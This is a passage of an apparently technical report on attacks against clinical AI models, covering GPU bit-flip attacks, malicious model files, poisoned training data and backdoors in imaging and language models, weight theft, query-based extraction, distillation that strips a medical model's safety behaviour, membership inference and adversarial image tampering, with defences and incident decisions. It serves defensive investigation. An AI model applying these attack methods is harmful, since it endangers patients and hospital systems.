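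In 2025 error correction looked like an adequate defence against Rowhammer. It took up 6.5% of the A6000's memory and slowed AI programs by 3–10%, a modest loss for a clinical system. The later attack in *GPUThor* (2026) weakens the case for relying on it. With error correction off, the attack caused between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four types of card. These included 387 double flips, which error correction can detect but not repair, and two triple flips, which it would miss altogether. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that, with error correction on, the attack gave an ordinary program full control of the host computer.

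Error correction is still useful for detecting an attack. According to TechRadar's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected*, the attack on an A6000 with error correction enabled forced the GPU to reset about every two hours, killing every program running on it, and triggered the card's own replacement flag within a day. A hospital that assumes repeated resets are a hardware fault and simply replaces the card could lose its best evidence of an attack. Failing cards also cause resets, so the team needs to find out what else was running at the time.

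Another attack, GPUBreach, is more worrying for clinical use than random damage. It corrupts the tables that record which memory belongs to which program, letting the attacker read and write GPU memory at will (The Hacker News, 2026). The attacker could then in principle make a careful edit like Han and colleagues' in the working copy, without changing the file or causing a sudden collapse in accuracy.

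### Downloaded models and files that run code

Few developers train a model from scratch. As *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* notes, clinical researchers often adapt a shared model to tasks such as summarising notes. Han and colleagues describe a common cycle in which one group downloads a model, fine-tunes it and uploads the result for others to use. Anyone in that chain can pass on an altered model, and Han and colleagues warn that an edit to a base model can persist in the chat versions that others build from it. The download site is also a target. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts many downloadable models.

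If the attacker's version is the only one in circulation, there is no clean copy to compare it with. Matching the file to a hash on the same download page shows only that it arrived intact. The developer should find out who made the model and whether its maker confirms the hash elsewhere.

Opening a weights file can also run malicious code on the computer. Many models built with PyTorch, a widely used AI library, are saved in a Python format called pickle. Pickle was designed to rebuild almost any object a program might save, so a pickle file contains instructions as well as numbers. A program that loads the file carries out these instructions, which can call other functions. An attacker can add instructions that start a malicious program and then load a model that works normally, so the user sees nothing wrong.

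In September 2025, the maintainers of MONAI, an open-source toolkit for building medical imaging models, disclosed three vulnerabilities affecting versions up to 1.5.0 (CVE-2025-58755 to CVE-2025-58757). One part of MONAI's code already used PyTorch's restricted loading mode, which is meant to block dangerous instructions, but the code that loaded checkpoints (weights saved during training) did not. A researcher who downloaded a malicious checkpoint to save training time could therefore run an attacker's program just by loading it. Another function unpacked pickle data without any safeguard. The third flaw allowed a zip archive to write files outside the intended folder and so overwrite other files on the machine.

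The signs of this attack are mostly in the AI server's behaviour rather than in clinical results. The server might start an unfamiliar process when a model loads, or connect to an address it has never contacted before, while the model's scores stay the same. The hidden program has the permissions of the account that loaded the file, so the team has to check everything that account can write to.

Developers can reduce the risk of a model file running malicious code by opening unknown files on an isolated machine with no patient data, and by preferring formats such as safetensors, which store only numbers and their descriptions. PyTorch's restricted loading mode (`weights_only=True`) also helps, but versions before 2.6 had a flaw that let a crafted file run code even in this mode. None of these measures detects altered weights, so a file that runs no code can still contain a model with a backdoor.

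### Poisoned training data

An attacker plants a backdoor through training by adding examples that pair a trigger with the wrong answer. For an imaging model, these might be scans that carry a particular small mark and are labelled "normal", whatever they show. Training reduces errors on all the examples, so the weights come to encode both the true signs of disease and the false rule about the mark. On scans without the mark, the model can be as accurate as a clean one.

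A good test result is weak evidence that a model has no hidden trigger, because the test scans may not contain the trigger. If a trigger occurs by chance in one scan in 10,000, a test on 1,000 scans has only about a 10% chance of including one (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰). If the attacker chooses a mark that never occurs naturally, the chance is zero.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a backdoor in language models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. According to Anthropic, which took part in the work, the researchers trained 72 models and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text of each. The documents taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor worked reliably at every model size with 250 documents but not with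 100.

The largest model was trained on about 260 billion tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes, so the 250 poisoned documents made up just 0.00016% of its training data. In the smallest training run, of 6 billion tokens, their share was more than 40 times larger. Diluting the poison with clean text made little difference, which weakens the case that a very large dataset protects against poisoning. Souly and colleagues report the same pattern for fine-tuning, the stage at which a hospital or vendor is most likely to add its own data.

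However, making a model produce gibberish is much easier than making it recommend the wrong drug only to certain patients. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviour, which earlier researchers had found harder to plant. The experiment supports taking small numbers of bad documents seriously, but it doesn't establish 250 as a threshold for clinical AI.

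In work summarised in AHRQ's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues simulated an attack on the Pile, a popular collection of training text, by adding false medical articles written by AI. NYU Langone, the team's hospital system, explains that an attacker could hide such articles in the code of ordinary web pages, where readers wouldn't see them but software that gathers training text would. When misinformation made up 0.001% of the training data, harmful answers rose by 4.8%, according to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*. Scores on standard benchmarks didn't change.

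Alber and colleagues also proposed checking a model's output against a knowledge graph, a database of medical concepts and the established relations between them, such as which drug treats which disease. Software picks out the medical claims in each answer and looks for matching relations in the graph. In a simulation, this method caught 91.9% of the harmful content. Its F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of alarms that are correct, was 85.7%. Together, the two figures imply that about one alarm in five was false.

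The check works without access to the weights, so a hospital could use it on a supplier's model. But it can't show that anyone poisoned the model, because an unpoisoned language model that invents a drug interaction would set off the same alarm. It is also likely to miss errors about a particular patient, since "Penicillin treats pneumonia" agrees with the graph even if the patient is allergic.

### What the figure of 100 to 500 samples rests on

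In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) claim that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise healthcare AI, usually with a success rate of at least 60%, regardless of the size of the dataset. They drew on 41 earlier studies rather than running their own experiments, and built eight attack scenarios that they clearly label as hypothetical.

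Little of the evidence for the headline figure comes from medical models. The five references cited for it include Souly and colleagues' gibberish experiment, two papers on general language models, and *BadNets*, a study of handwritten digits and traffic signs. For imaging networks, Abtahi and colleagues give a success rate of 70–95% with 100 to 500 poisoned images. They describe the underlying data as versions of CIFAR and ImageNet, two standard photograph collections, with "some medical imaging datasets", and don't separate the medical results. Elsewhere they cite two papers to show that small samples have poisoned medical imaging models, but one is *BadNets* and the other is about whether AI can recognise a patient's race from a scan.

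The lower end of the range is doubtful too, since 100 documents were not enough in Souly and colleagues' main experiment. The estimate that hospitals would take 6 to 12 months to detect an attack is expert judgement, and the paper also gives 6 to 24 months. The threat is still plausible, because scans and photographs pass through similar networks and there is no obvious reason why medical images would be immune. A hospital can sensibly assume in its planning that one insider could add enough bad examples, but an investigator shouldn't quote these figures as a product's measured vulnerability.

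Abtahi and colleagues argue persuasively that radiology technicians, pathology staff, data analysts and research coordinators could poison a model without touching it, because their jobs allow them to add or label training examples. A hospital that trains its own model is exposed in the same way, and probably has fewer security specialists than a large vendor.

One of their examples also suggests a practical defence. Fifty institutions each contribute 20,000 images, and somebody at one of them adds 250 poisoned ones. The poison is 0.025% of the pool, which the authors call invisible to statistical checks. But it is about 1.2% of that institution's contribution. Suppose an auditor reviews 200 images at random:

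- From the whole pool, the chance of drawing at least one poisoned image is 1 − 0.99975²⁰⁰, or about 5%.
- From the affected institution, it is 1 − 0.9877²⁰⁰, or about 92%.

The auditor still has to recognise that the image is wrong, which is possible if the label contradicts the scan but difficult if the alteration is subtle. Even so, checking each contribution before pooling is much better than sampling the finished dataset.

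### Poisoned updates

Some models keep learning after they enter use. If software retrains a model on the hospital's archive every few months, an attacker can corrupt the model by altering reports or labels in the archive, without breaking into the AI server. The fault then appears after a retraining date. If the team keeps every past version, it can run the same stored cases through the old and new models and compare the results. Records of which data went into each version help narrow the search for the cause.

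Federated learning, in which several hospitals train a shared model without pooling their patients' data, makes this tracing harder. Each hospital trains a copy locally and sends the changes in the weights to a coordinator, which averages them and returns the result to every hospital. The coordinator never receives the scans, so nobody outside a hospital can audit its scans as in the example above.

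Averaging participants' updates gives some protection. With 20 equal participants, if the other 19 send no change, an attacker must send a change of 0.20 to move a weight by 0.01 in one round. A coordinator that limits the size of updates or discards outliers would catch a change that large. The attacker can respond by sending smaller changes over many rounds. Abtahi and colleagues consider existing robust averaging methods inadequate against sophisticated attackers, though the work they cite is again from general machine learning. An investigator should ask whether the coordinator kept each participant's updates, because the average alone doesn't show which participant sent which change.

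Abtahi and colleagues recommend running several models from different vendors, along with earlier versions of the same model, and investigating when one starts to disagree with the rest about a particular group of patients. This is sensible because an attacker would rarely poison every model at once. They acknowledge that nobody has validated the approach in clinical use or worked out its cost. Ordinary drift can also cause disagreement. Models from different vendors may share a base model, so they could all have inherited the same backdoor and would then agree with one another.

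### Hashes, signatures and checks at load time

A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters. Changing a single bit gives a completely different string, and there is no known practical way to make a second file with the same string. The manufacturer computes the hash of the released weights, and the hospital computes the hash of its own copy. If the hashes match, the files are identical.

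The reference hash has to come from somewhere the attacker couldn't reach, because an intruder who controls the AI server can replace both the weights and any hash stored beside them. The hash also differs after harmless local changes, such as converting the model to another file format or storing its weights with fewer digits so that it runs faster. The hospital should record a new hash after each authorised change.

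Han and colleagues suggest hashing either all the weights or a subset, and say that nobody has tested such schemes thoroughly at scale. Hashing the whole file is better, because a hash that covers a random tenth of a model's matrices will miss nine out of ten edits confined to one matrix.

A digital signature also shows who released the file. The manufacturer combines the hash with a secret key to make the signature, and anyone can check it with a matching public key. An attacker who replaces the weights can compute a new hash but can't produce the manufacturer's signature without the secret key. If someone steals that key, files they sign will pass as genuine until the manufacturer withdraws the key.

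A hospital that verifies a model file only at installation won't notice if somebody replaces it later. It is safer for the software to verify the signature every time it loads the model, before it reads anything else in the file, because a malicious pickle file does its damage during loading. The software should also check the version number, since an old release still has a valid signature.

Portable scanners and wearable monitors may run the model on the device itself, where an attacker might have physical access. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier survey that covers tampered updates and deliberately induced hardware faults on very small devices. The survey found that many strong protections need too much computing power for these devices, but that secure boot, in which the device checks its software each time it starts, remains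 practical. That check has to include the model file.

| What happened | Hash checked at installation | Signature checked at every load | Weights in memory rechecked during use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone altered the file during delivery | Detects it, if the reference came by another route | Detects it | Detects it, if the reference came from a clean file |
| Someone altered the file after installation | Misses it | Detects it at the next load | Detects it, if the reference came from a clean file |
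| Someone put back an old signed version | Misses it, if it happened after installation | Misses it, unless the software also checks the version | Detects it, if the reference is for the current version |
| An attack flipped bits in memory | Misses it | Misses it | Detects it at the next check |
| Someone stole the key and signed a false file | Detects it, if the reference came by another route | Misses it | Detects it, if the reference came from a clean file |
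| The manufacturer trained on poisoned data | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

The last row follows because a signature shows only who signed a file and that nobody has altered it since. Suppose an honest manufacturer unknowingly collects 250 poisoned scans in January, trains a model on them in February, gets good test results in March and signs the model in April. In June a hospital verifies the signature, finds it valid and loads the model with the backdoor still in it.

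Finding such a fault depends on records from before the signing. Han and colleagues propose keeping a permanent history of every change to a model and requiring each update to pass medical tests before anyone accepts it. A manufacturer could extend the history to training data by hashing each batch and recording which versions used it. The hashes wouldn't reveal a poisoned batch either, but once someone discovered one, the manufacturer could tell within hours which hospitals were running a model trained on it.

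## Assessing the theft of model weights

A matching hash shows that nobody has altered a weights file, but not whether somebody has copied it. Copying the file gives a thief the model itself. Someone who can't reach the file may still try model extraction, which means sending the running model many queries and training an imitation on its answers.

### Copying the file

The thief needs read access to one place that holds the weights, such as the AI server, a backup, an engineer's laptop or the supplier's own storage, which the hospital usually can't inspect. The thief finds the file, often compresses it, and sends it out of the network. To reproduce the hospital's results exactly, the thief also needs the preprocessing code and the decision threshold, which may be in nearby folders.

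The data transferred in a theft of model weights can be small. An image model with 25 million weights, at four bytes each, takes up 100 megabytes, about as much as the four uncompressed images in one woman's mammogram. A language model with 8 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 16 gigabytes, and a transfer of that size is easier to spot in a network log.

Many servers don't record who reads a file unless an administrator has switched that on, so an empty log may mean only that recording was off. Where records exist, they will include routine reads by the AI software, which reads the weights file whenever it starts, and by the backup program.

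### Extraction through queries

An attacker gets an account, or borrows a clinician's, and collects some inputs. They submit these to the clinical model, save its answers and train their own model on the inputs and answers until it responds similarly. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) distinguishes attackers who have data resembling the original training set from those who have none. An attacker without such data generates artificial inputs and uses the clinical model's answers to improve the next batch.

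| Record | File copied | Model extracted |
|---|---|---|
| File access log | A read by an unusual account, or when no program was loading the model | Nothing |
| Network log | A large outbound transfer, perhaps split into parts | More of the usual requests and answers |
| Query log | Nothing | Many inputs from one account or a group of accounts |
| Submitted images | Nothing | Images with no matching patient or order, near-identical video frames, non-medical pictures |
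| Hash of the weights | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Innocent explanations | Backup, server move, service visit | Research project, product evaluation, reprocessing of old scans |

A single extraction query usually looks harmless, so *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) looks for attacks in traffic over a period, where weak signals add up. The hypothetical screening programme of 30,000 women sends its model 120,000 images a year, or about 330 a day. An attacker who spread 5,000 queries over the year would add about 14 a day, or only one or two per account if they used ten accounts. A simple limit on volume would miss this. Comparing each query with the hospital's list of ordered examinations would be much more likely to catch it.

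### How good the copies are

Raj, Swaika and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk of Stealing Proprietary Models for Medical Imaging Tasks*, extracted a model for detecting gallbladder cancer on ultrasound. They sent it 5,000 frames from public ultrasound videos and received only the top label for each. They trained several copies on those labels and on frames they had not submitted. The original was 90% accurate and the best copy was 77% accurate.

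Raj and colleagues stress that this copy outperformed two radiologists, who had scored 70% and 68% in earlier work. It caught more cancers than they had, with a sensitivity of 90%, but also raised more false alarms. The test set was small (the accuracy figures are consistent with 122 images). Extraction worked less well on a second model, which identifies COVID-19 on lung ultrasound. The best copy was 66% accurate, compared with 90% for the original, and recognised only 40% of COVID-19 cases, compared with 83%.

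Models that write reports are also vulnerable to extraction. Shen, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Multimodal Model Stealing Attacks via Adversarial Domain Alignment*, copied CheXagent, which describes chest X-rays, using 1,500 queries and no medical images. They started with 500 everyday photographs and repeatedly added faint noise to make the model's reports more varied. Their copies reached 74–99% of the original's score for clinical content. The top figure overstates the method's success because that copy started from a version of CheXagent with only its language component reset. A copy that started from a general-purpose model reached about 75%. A hospital could block this particular attack fairly easily by rejecting any input that isn't a chest X-ray.

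The two results show that a few thousand queries can be enough to build a usable imitation of a model. However, both teams worked with openly available models that they treated as black boxes, so neither result shows how well a commercial product with its own access controls would resist copying.

### Designing attacks on the copy

A thief can use the copy to design adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so that the model gives a wrong output. With the exact weights, the thief can test each altered image offline, and any image that fools the copy will also fool the hospital's model if the preprocessing matches. If the thief has only an extracted copy, an image that fools it may not fool the hospital's model. The chance that it will depends on how often the two models agree, and the best agreement that Raj and colleagues achieved on the gallbladder images was 80%.

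An attacker can benefit greatly from having the exact weights. *Defending against adversarial attacks on Covid-19 classifier* describes attacks designed on a stand-in model and then tried on a separate target model trained on the same collection of chest images. The attacks cut the stand-in's accuracy from 91% to 8%, but the target's only from 87% to 64–67%.

In other experiments, attacks transferred much better. The attack in *LatAtk* succeeded on average 37% of the time on skin images and 89% on retinal images, in tests with two possible diagnoses. Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026), in *When Background Matters*, designed their attack on four public general-purpose models and hid the changes in the image background, away from the diseased area. On 100 chest X-rays, the attack made one specialised medical model choose the wrong class more than 90% of the time, even though they had no stolen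 copy of that model.

*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Curl, Ampomah and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest set of results, covering 3,500 combinations of model, attack and dataset, with average transfer rates from 53% to 100%. But the researchers never trained their models on the medical images, so these rates reveal little about working diagnostic software. The better evidence supports transfer rates from roughly 25% to 90%, depending on the images and the models, so an investigator shouldn't assume that an attack designed on an imperfect copy will fail.

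### Learning who was in the training data

In a membership inference attack, someone who already has a patient's record tries to find out whether the developer used it to train the model. *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016) introduced the method, which works because models tend to make slightly more confident predictions about examples they were trained on. If every training patient had a particular disease, confirming that someone was among them reveals the diagnosis. MCML (2026), a Munich research centre, gives the example of a model that uses blood tests to predict whether cancer immunotherapy will work.

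Knolle, Menten and colleagues measured this risk for individual patients in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (*Nature*, June 2026). They used seven datasets of chest X-rays, mammograms, skin and eye images, heart tracings and emergency records. For each dataset, they trained 200 models on random halves of the patients, so about 100 models had learned from any given record and about 100 had not. They then compared the two groups' confidence in the correct answer for that record.

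Their score is the probability that a model trained on the record is more confident about it than a model that wasn't. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. If the two groups' confidence values (on a logarithmic scale) have means μ₁ and μ₀ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₀, the score is Φ((μ₁ − μ₀) ÷ √(σ₁² + σ₀²)), where Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. Two invented patients, with both standard deviations at 0.8, show how much it can vary:

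- For an unusual scan, the means are 3.0 and 1.0, or about 95% and 73% confidence. The score is Φ(2.0 ÷ 1.13) = 0.96.
- For an ordinary scan, the means are 2.1 and 2.0. The score is Φ(0.1 ÷ 1.13) = 0.54.

The attacks did little better than guessing on average across all patients, but they worked very well on a small group in every dataset. On the skin images, the share of patients with a score of at least 0.95 rose from none with the smallest model to one in ten with a much larger one. Each patient was given the score of their most exposed record, which assumes that the attacker has that record. But the attack still worked on some emergency patients with only their age, sex, main complaints and vital signs.

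The most exposed patients often came from groups with few records in the training data. In the emergency dataset, patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, appeared among the most vulnerable 1% of records 126% more often than expected from their share of the dataset. The excess was 31% for Black patients and 18% for patients with cancer. In the mammogram dataset, the excess was 1,179% for images with findings suspicious of cancer, although the models were trained only to classify breast density.

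Knolle and colleagues also ran a more realistic attack on two published chest X-ray models, with a single comparison model and no access to the training data. The scores were 0.61 and 0.65 over all records, but they are harder to interpret because the members and non-members came from different hospitals.

Membership inference attacks arguably matter less than they seem to. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) argues that they threaten privacy only when they are extremely precise and the data meet strict, often improbable conditions. Suppose an attack recognises half of the training patients and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among 1,000 people, ten of whom were in the training data, it would flag five correctly and about ten wrongly. If the model was trained on data from a general screening programme, even a correct flag may reveal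 only that a woman had a mammogram. The concern is much stronger for a model trained on one clinic's HIV or cancer patients.

The Nature study assumed an attacker who could only query the model. Knolle and colleagues regard access to the weights as a larger threat, but didn't test it. *Threats and vulnerabilities in artificial intelligence and agentic AI models* describes rounding the confidence scores as a defence, but this no longer protects patients once the weights are stolen, because the thief can get exact values offline. A copy made by querying the model probably reveals less about individual patients than the stolen weights do, because it learned from the attacker's images rather than the patients' own. Language models can also reproduce passages from their training text, and *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models* warns that rare sequences, which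 are common in clinical records, are the most exposed.

### Passing off an altered copy

A thief can edit the stolen weights, perhaps with a method like that of Han and colleagues, and offer the result as an update or a leaked version of the real product. The altered model would look and behave like the original in most cases. Software that checks the manufacturer's signature would reject it, so the more likely victims are researchers and small clinics that install models by hand. They may never have been the manufacturer's customers, which makes them hard to warn.

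A copied model can be dangerous even if nobody has edited it. In *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, Jahan and Sun (2025) sent 48,000 queries to a medical language model and trained a copy for about $12. The copy gave unsafe answers to 86% of prompts designed to elicit them, compared with 66% for the original. It answered ordinary medical questions much as the original did, so a clinic that tested it on such questions would have little reason to suspect a problem.

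### Whether theft alone is a patient-safety incident

The case against treating the theft of model weights as a danger to patients is that their results stay the same if the hospital's own weights, inputs and settings are unchanged. The thief may only want to avoid the cost of developing a model. An attacker who wants to change a result still has to get an altered image into the hospital's systems, and a copy of the weights doesn't help with that.

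However, the theft makes a later attack easier to carry out and harder to notice. Without a copy, an attacker has to guess or practise on the live system, where failed attempts leave traces. Attackers also need less technical skill than they used to. In *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, Eniolade (2026) gave AI agents a clinical prediction model, patient data and written instructions for four security tests, including adversarial examples and membership inference. Two of the three AI models completed all 18 of their runs, one at a total cost of $8 and the other at $12. The experiment used fairly simple models of tabular data and was meant to help hospitals test their own systems. But the agents started with the model file, which a thief would also have.

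On balance, theft alone should count as a security incident that requires a patient-safety assessment. Recording it as a patient-safety incident would fill the hospital's safety register with events that affected nobody's care. The assessment should start the same day, and the theft should be reclassified as a patient-safety incident if the thief could also write to the model or the image archive, or if an altered copy is found in use. Urgency also depends on how clinicians use the output. It is greater when the model issues "normal" results automatically than when a radiologist reads each mammogram in full, because the radiologist's reading is a safeguard. Any legal duty to report should be assessed separately.

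If a model's weights were already public, copying them adds almost no risk, because anyone could have designed attacks on the model before the break-in. The hospital should have assumed from the start that attackers had it. The important questions are how the intruder got in, whether they could change anything, and whether they took anything that wasn't public, such as local settings or patient data.

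Fine-tuned versions of public models fall in between. *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification* found that attackers can exploit the origin these versions share with the public models by using ordinary photographs, without the medical training images. Theft of the fine-tuned weights still matters for privacy because the weights may hold traces of the hospital's patient data.

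### Decisions after a theft

The team should first close the thief's access and, if that access included permission to write, check for tampering.

Retraining is usually the manufacturer's decision. It only partly helps, because a new model trained on the same data is likely to share some of the old one's weaknesses. The COVID-19 experiment gives a rough idea of the benefit. The attack still reduced a separately trained model's accuracy by about 20 points, instead of 83. The new version also needs testing and perhaps regulatory review. Retraining is worth the trouble if the thief has a realistic way to alter inputs and no clinician independently checks the results.

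Differential privacy adds random noise during training to limit the influence of any one record. Introducing it after a theft can protect patients in later versions of the model, but not in the stolen one. Knolle and colleagues found that stronger settings reduced the attacks' success, but that full protection requires applying the limit to each patient rather than each record. Knolle told Physics World (2026) that hospitals have not widely adopted such tools.

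Changing the decision threshold is rarely a good response to the theft. Lowering it from 0.40 to 0.35 would catch an altered mammogram that scores 0.38, but an attacker with the weights can push the score down to 0.10. The new threshold would also apply to every patient. If it raised the false-alarm rate from 8% to 10% in the hypothetical programme, about 600 more healthy women would be flagged each year (29,820 × 0.02).

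Query limits can slow an extraction under way, but they do nothing once someone has the file. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) describes attackers who spread their queries over many accounts, so a limit should cover the whole organisation and not just each user. Hiding the scores is easy but didn't stop Raj and colleagues, who used only labels. They also tested three defences that deliberately distort the model's answers, and none worked consistently. Hospitals should not accept a result like that of one defence, which cut the original model's accuracy from 89% to 80% while one of the copies became more accurate.

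The manufacturer should warn its customers promptly, because a warning takes little effort and they are the most likely to receive a false update. It should name the stolen version, give the correct hash and explain how genuine updates arrive. Radiologists need only be asked to report any scan on which the AI misses something obvious, and to keep the original file. Whether to tell the patients whose data trained the model depends mainly on what being in the training data would reveal about them. If the model learned only from people with one stigmatised disease, they have a strong claim to know, even if nobody can say whether the thief will try to identify them.

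## Recognising manipulated images, signals and processing steps

A model can give wrong results even when its weights are as the manufacturer released them. Someone can alter the patient's image, the software that prepares it for the model, or the settings and displays that turn the model's score into a warning. The hash of the weights file still matches in all these cases, so the investigator has to examine the rest of the inference pipeline.

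### The mathematics of an adversarial example

An adversarial example starts from a genuine input. Let x be the original image as a list of pixel values, y the correct answer, θ the weights, and L the loss, which is the measure of error that training reduces. The attacker looks for a small change d that increases the error as much as possible:

- maximise L(θ, x + d, y), changing no pixel by more than ε

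In a simplified example, a model takes an image with four pixels. It multiplies each pixel's value by a weight, adds the results and subtracts 1.6. The software marks the image if the total is above 0.

- The weights are (3, −2, 4, −1) and the pixels are (0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.7).
- The total is 1.8 − 1.0 + 1.6 − 0.7 − 1.6 = 0.1, so the software marks the image.
- With ε = 0.02, the attacker lowers the pixels with positive weights and raises the others, so d = (−0.02, 0.02, −0.02, 0.02).
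- The total changes by −0.02 × (3 + 2 + 4 + 1) = −0.2. It is now −0.1, and the mark disappears.

In a larger image, many tiny changes add up. Suppose there are 10,000 pixels and every weight is either 0.1 or −0.1. Changing each pixel by 0.02 in the most harmful direction moves the total by 0.02 × 0.1 × 10,000 = 20. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move it by only 0.02 × 0.1 × √10,000 = 0.2. A model can therefore work well despite ordinary scanner noise and still fail on equally faint noise that an attacker has chosen.

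Neural networks aren't linear, but over small changes they behave roughly as if they were. The gradient, written ∇L, shows how strongly each pixel affects the error at a given point. A common method, projected gradient descent, moves every pixel a small step α in the harmful direction, trims any change larger than ε, recalculates the gradient and repeats:

- next image = trim(current image + α × sign(∇L))

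Calculating the gradient exactly requires the model's weights. An attacker without them can use a stand-in model and hope that the result transfers.

The same mathematics applies to signals, because a heart tracing is a list of voltages. *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification* describes universal perturbations, which are single patterns that can fool a network when added to any sample. An attacker who controlled the link from a heart monitor might therefore need only one pattern for all patients. Simple linear models, such as basic risk scores, are also vulnerable.

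### The first medical demonstrations

Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues tested attacks on three kinds of medical image in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018), which was followed by an article in *Science* in 2019. They trained one model to find diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, another to find collapsed lungs on chest X-rays and a third to find melanoma in skin images. They then attacked each model with invisible noise and with a visible patch placed on the image. The table shows each model's accuracy.

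| Images given to the model | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| Invisible noise, designed on the model itself | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Invisible noise, designed on a stand-in | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Adversarial patch, designed on the model itself | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial patch, designed on a stand-in | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Ordinary patch, cut from a real image of the wrong class | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

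An accuracy of 0% on a yes-or-no question means the attack reversed every answer. The models' confidence scores were also high, averaging about 100% when the noise was designed using the model itself, so a high score is not evidence that an image is genuine. The stand-ins had the same architecture as their targets, which helped the attacker. The researchers tested their own copies of published designs, not commercial products.

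*CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019), the other founding study, altered the scans themselves. A generative adversarial network consists of one network that makes false images and another that learns to spot them, and training them together makes the fakes more realistic. Mirsky and colleagues trained one such pair to add lung nodules to CT scans and another to remove them. The software cuts a small cube out of the scan, blanks its centre, fills the gap to fit the surrounding anatomy, adds matching noise and pastes the cube back.

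Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, read 80 complete scans without knowing that any were altered. The software had added cancer to 30 scans and removed it from 30, and the other 20 were genuine. The radiologists diagnosed cancer in 89 of 90 readings of the scans with added cancer, and missed the removal in 81 of 90 readings of the scans with cancer removed. They made one error in 60 readings of genuine scans. The paper's headline figure for removals is 94%, but these counts give 90%. The paper also reports that the attack fooled a prizewinning screening model every time, but its detailed results show that the model detected cancer in 4 of the 30 scans with removals.

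Warning the radiologists about the attack had limited benefit. They then read 20 more scans and still misdiagnosed 60% of those with added cancer and 87% of those with cancer removed. There were only five scans of each type, so these percentages are imprecise. The radiologists also suspected that some genuine scans had been altered, which could make them reluctant to report a real attack.

In a separate test, with a hospital's permission, the researchers entered its radiology department at night and took 30 seconds to connect a small computer between a CT scanner and the network. They then intercepted a scan of a medical dummy, which the scanner had sent unencrypted, and collected the passwords of more than 27 staff within ten minutes. The archive software's supplier, which had over 2,000 installations, told the researchers that hospitals using the software did not encrypt this traffic. But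 the altered scans that the radiologists read came from a public collection, so the study didn't test the whole attack on a working clinical service.

An investigator needs to distinguish these two kinds of manipulation because they defeat different safeguards. A radiologist who reads the full scan can overrule an AI misled by adversarial noise, because the disease is still visible. But if someone has painted out the tumour, the radiologist and the AI will probably both miss it.

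### Newer models and more realistic attackers

Recent attacks produce images that look more natural. In *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to redraw each X-ray, adjusting the generator's text prompt until a classifier failed. AUROC is the chance that a model scores a diseased image above a healthy one, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The classifier's AUROC fell to between 0.39 and 0.56 for detecting one lung condition, and between 0.44 and 0.49 for detecting several.

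Clinicians' readings stayed the same for 95.9% of the single-condition images but only 73.8% of the others. In the roughly one-quarter of those other images where readings changed, the attack may have altered the visible evidence as well as the model's output. The method also needs the classifier's gradients, so it represents an attacker who has the model rather than one who can only send it images.

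Ghosh and colleagues tested their attack, which needs no access to the target, on models that describe images in words. A language model rated how well the attack changed the diagnosis, on a scale from 0 to 1. The attack scored 0.75 and 0.79 against two open general-purpose models, 0.68 and 0.39 against two medical ones, and about 0.46 against Gemini 2.5 Pro, now an old Google model. These scores aren't the share of patients who would be misdiagnosed. The attack could change each pixel by up to 6% of the brightness range. When the researchers cut that limit to a quarter of its size, the score against one of the open models fell from 0.74 to 0.43.

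A realistic attacker still has to get the altered image into the hospital's systems. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) lists scanners, storage and the network as possible entry points, but its tests used 100 stored chest X-rays, not a hospital network. Some attacks need neither the model's weights nor a substitute model. Eniolade's AI agents carried out one that uses only the model's answers to move an input gradually across the decision boundary.

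### Defences inside the model

Detectors are meant to flag adversarial images before the model's answer reaches a clinician. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2019) found that medical images are more vulnerable to these attacks than everyday photographs, but that the attacks are easier to detect, according to *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Diagnostic Models by Adversarial Attack* (2021).

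*Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) proposes altering each image slightly and checking how much the prediction changes. A hospital could add this step without retraining its model. The paper reports unusually high detection rates against attackers who have the model, and claims that nobody can design an attack to get round the detector. That claim deserves scepticism, because researchers had already quickly broken a series of promising defences, as Finlayson and colleagues pointed out in 2018, and failing to find a way round a detector doesn't prove that none exists.

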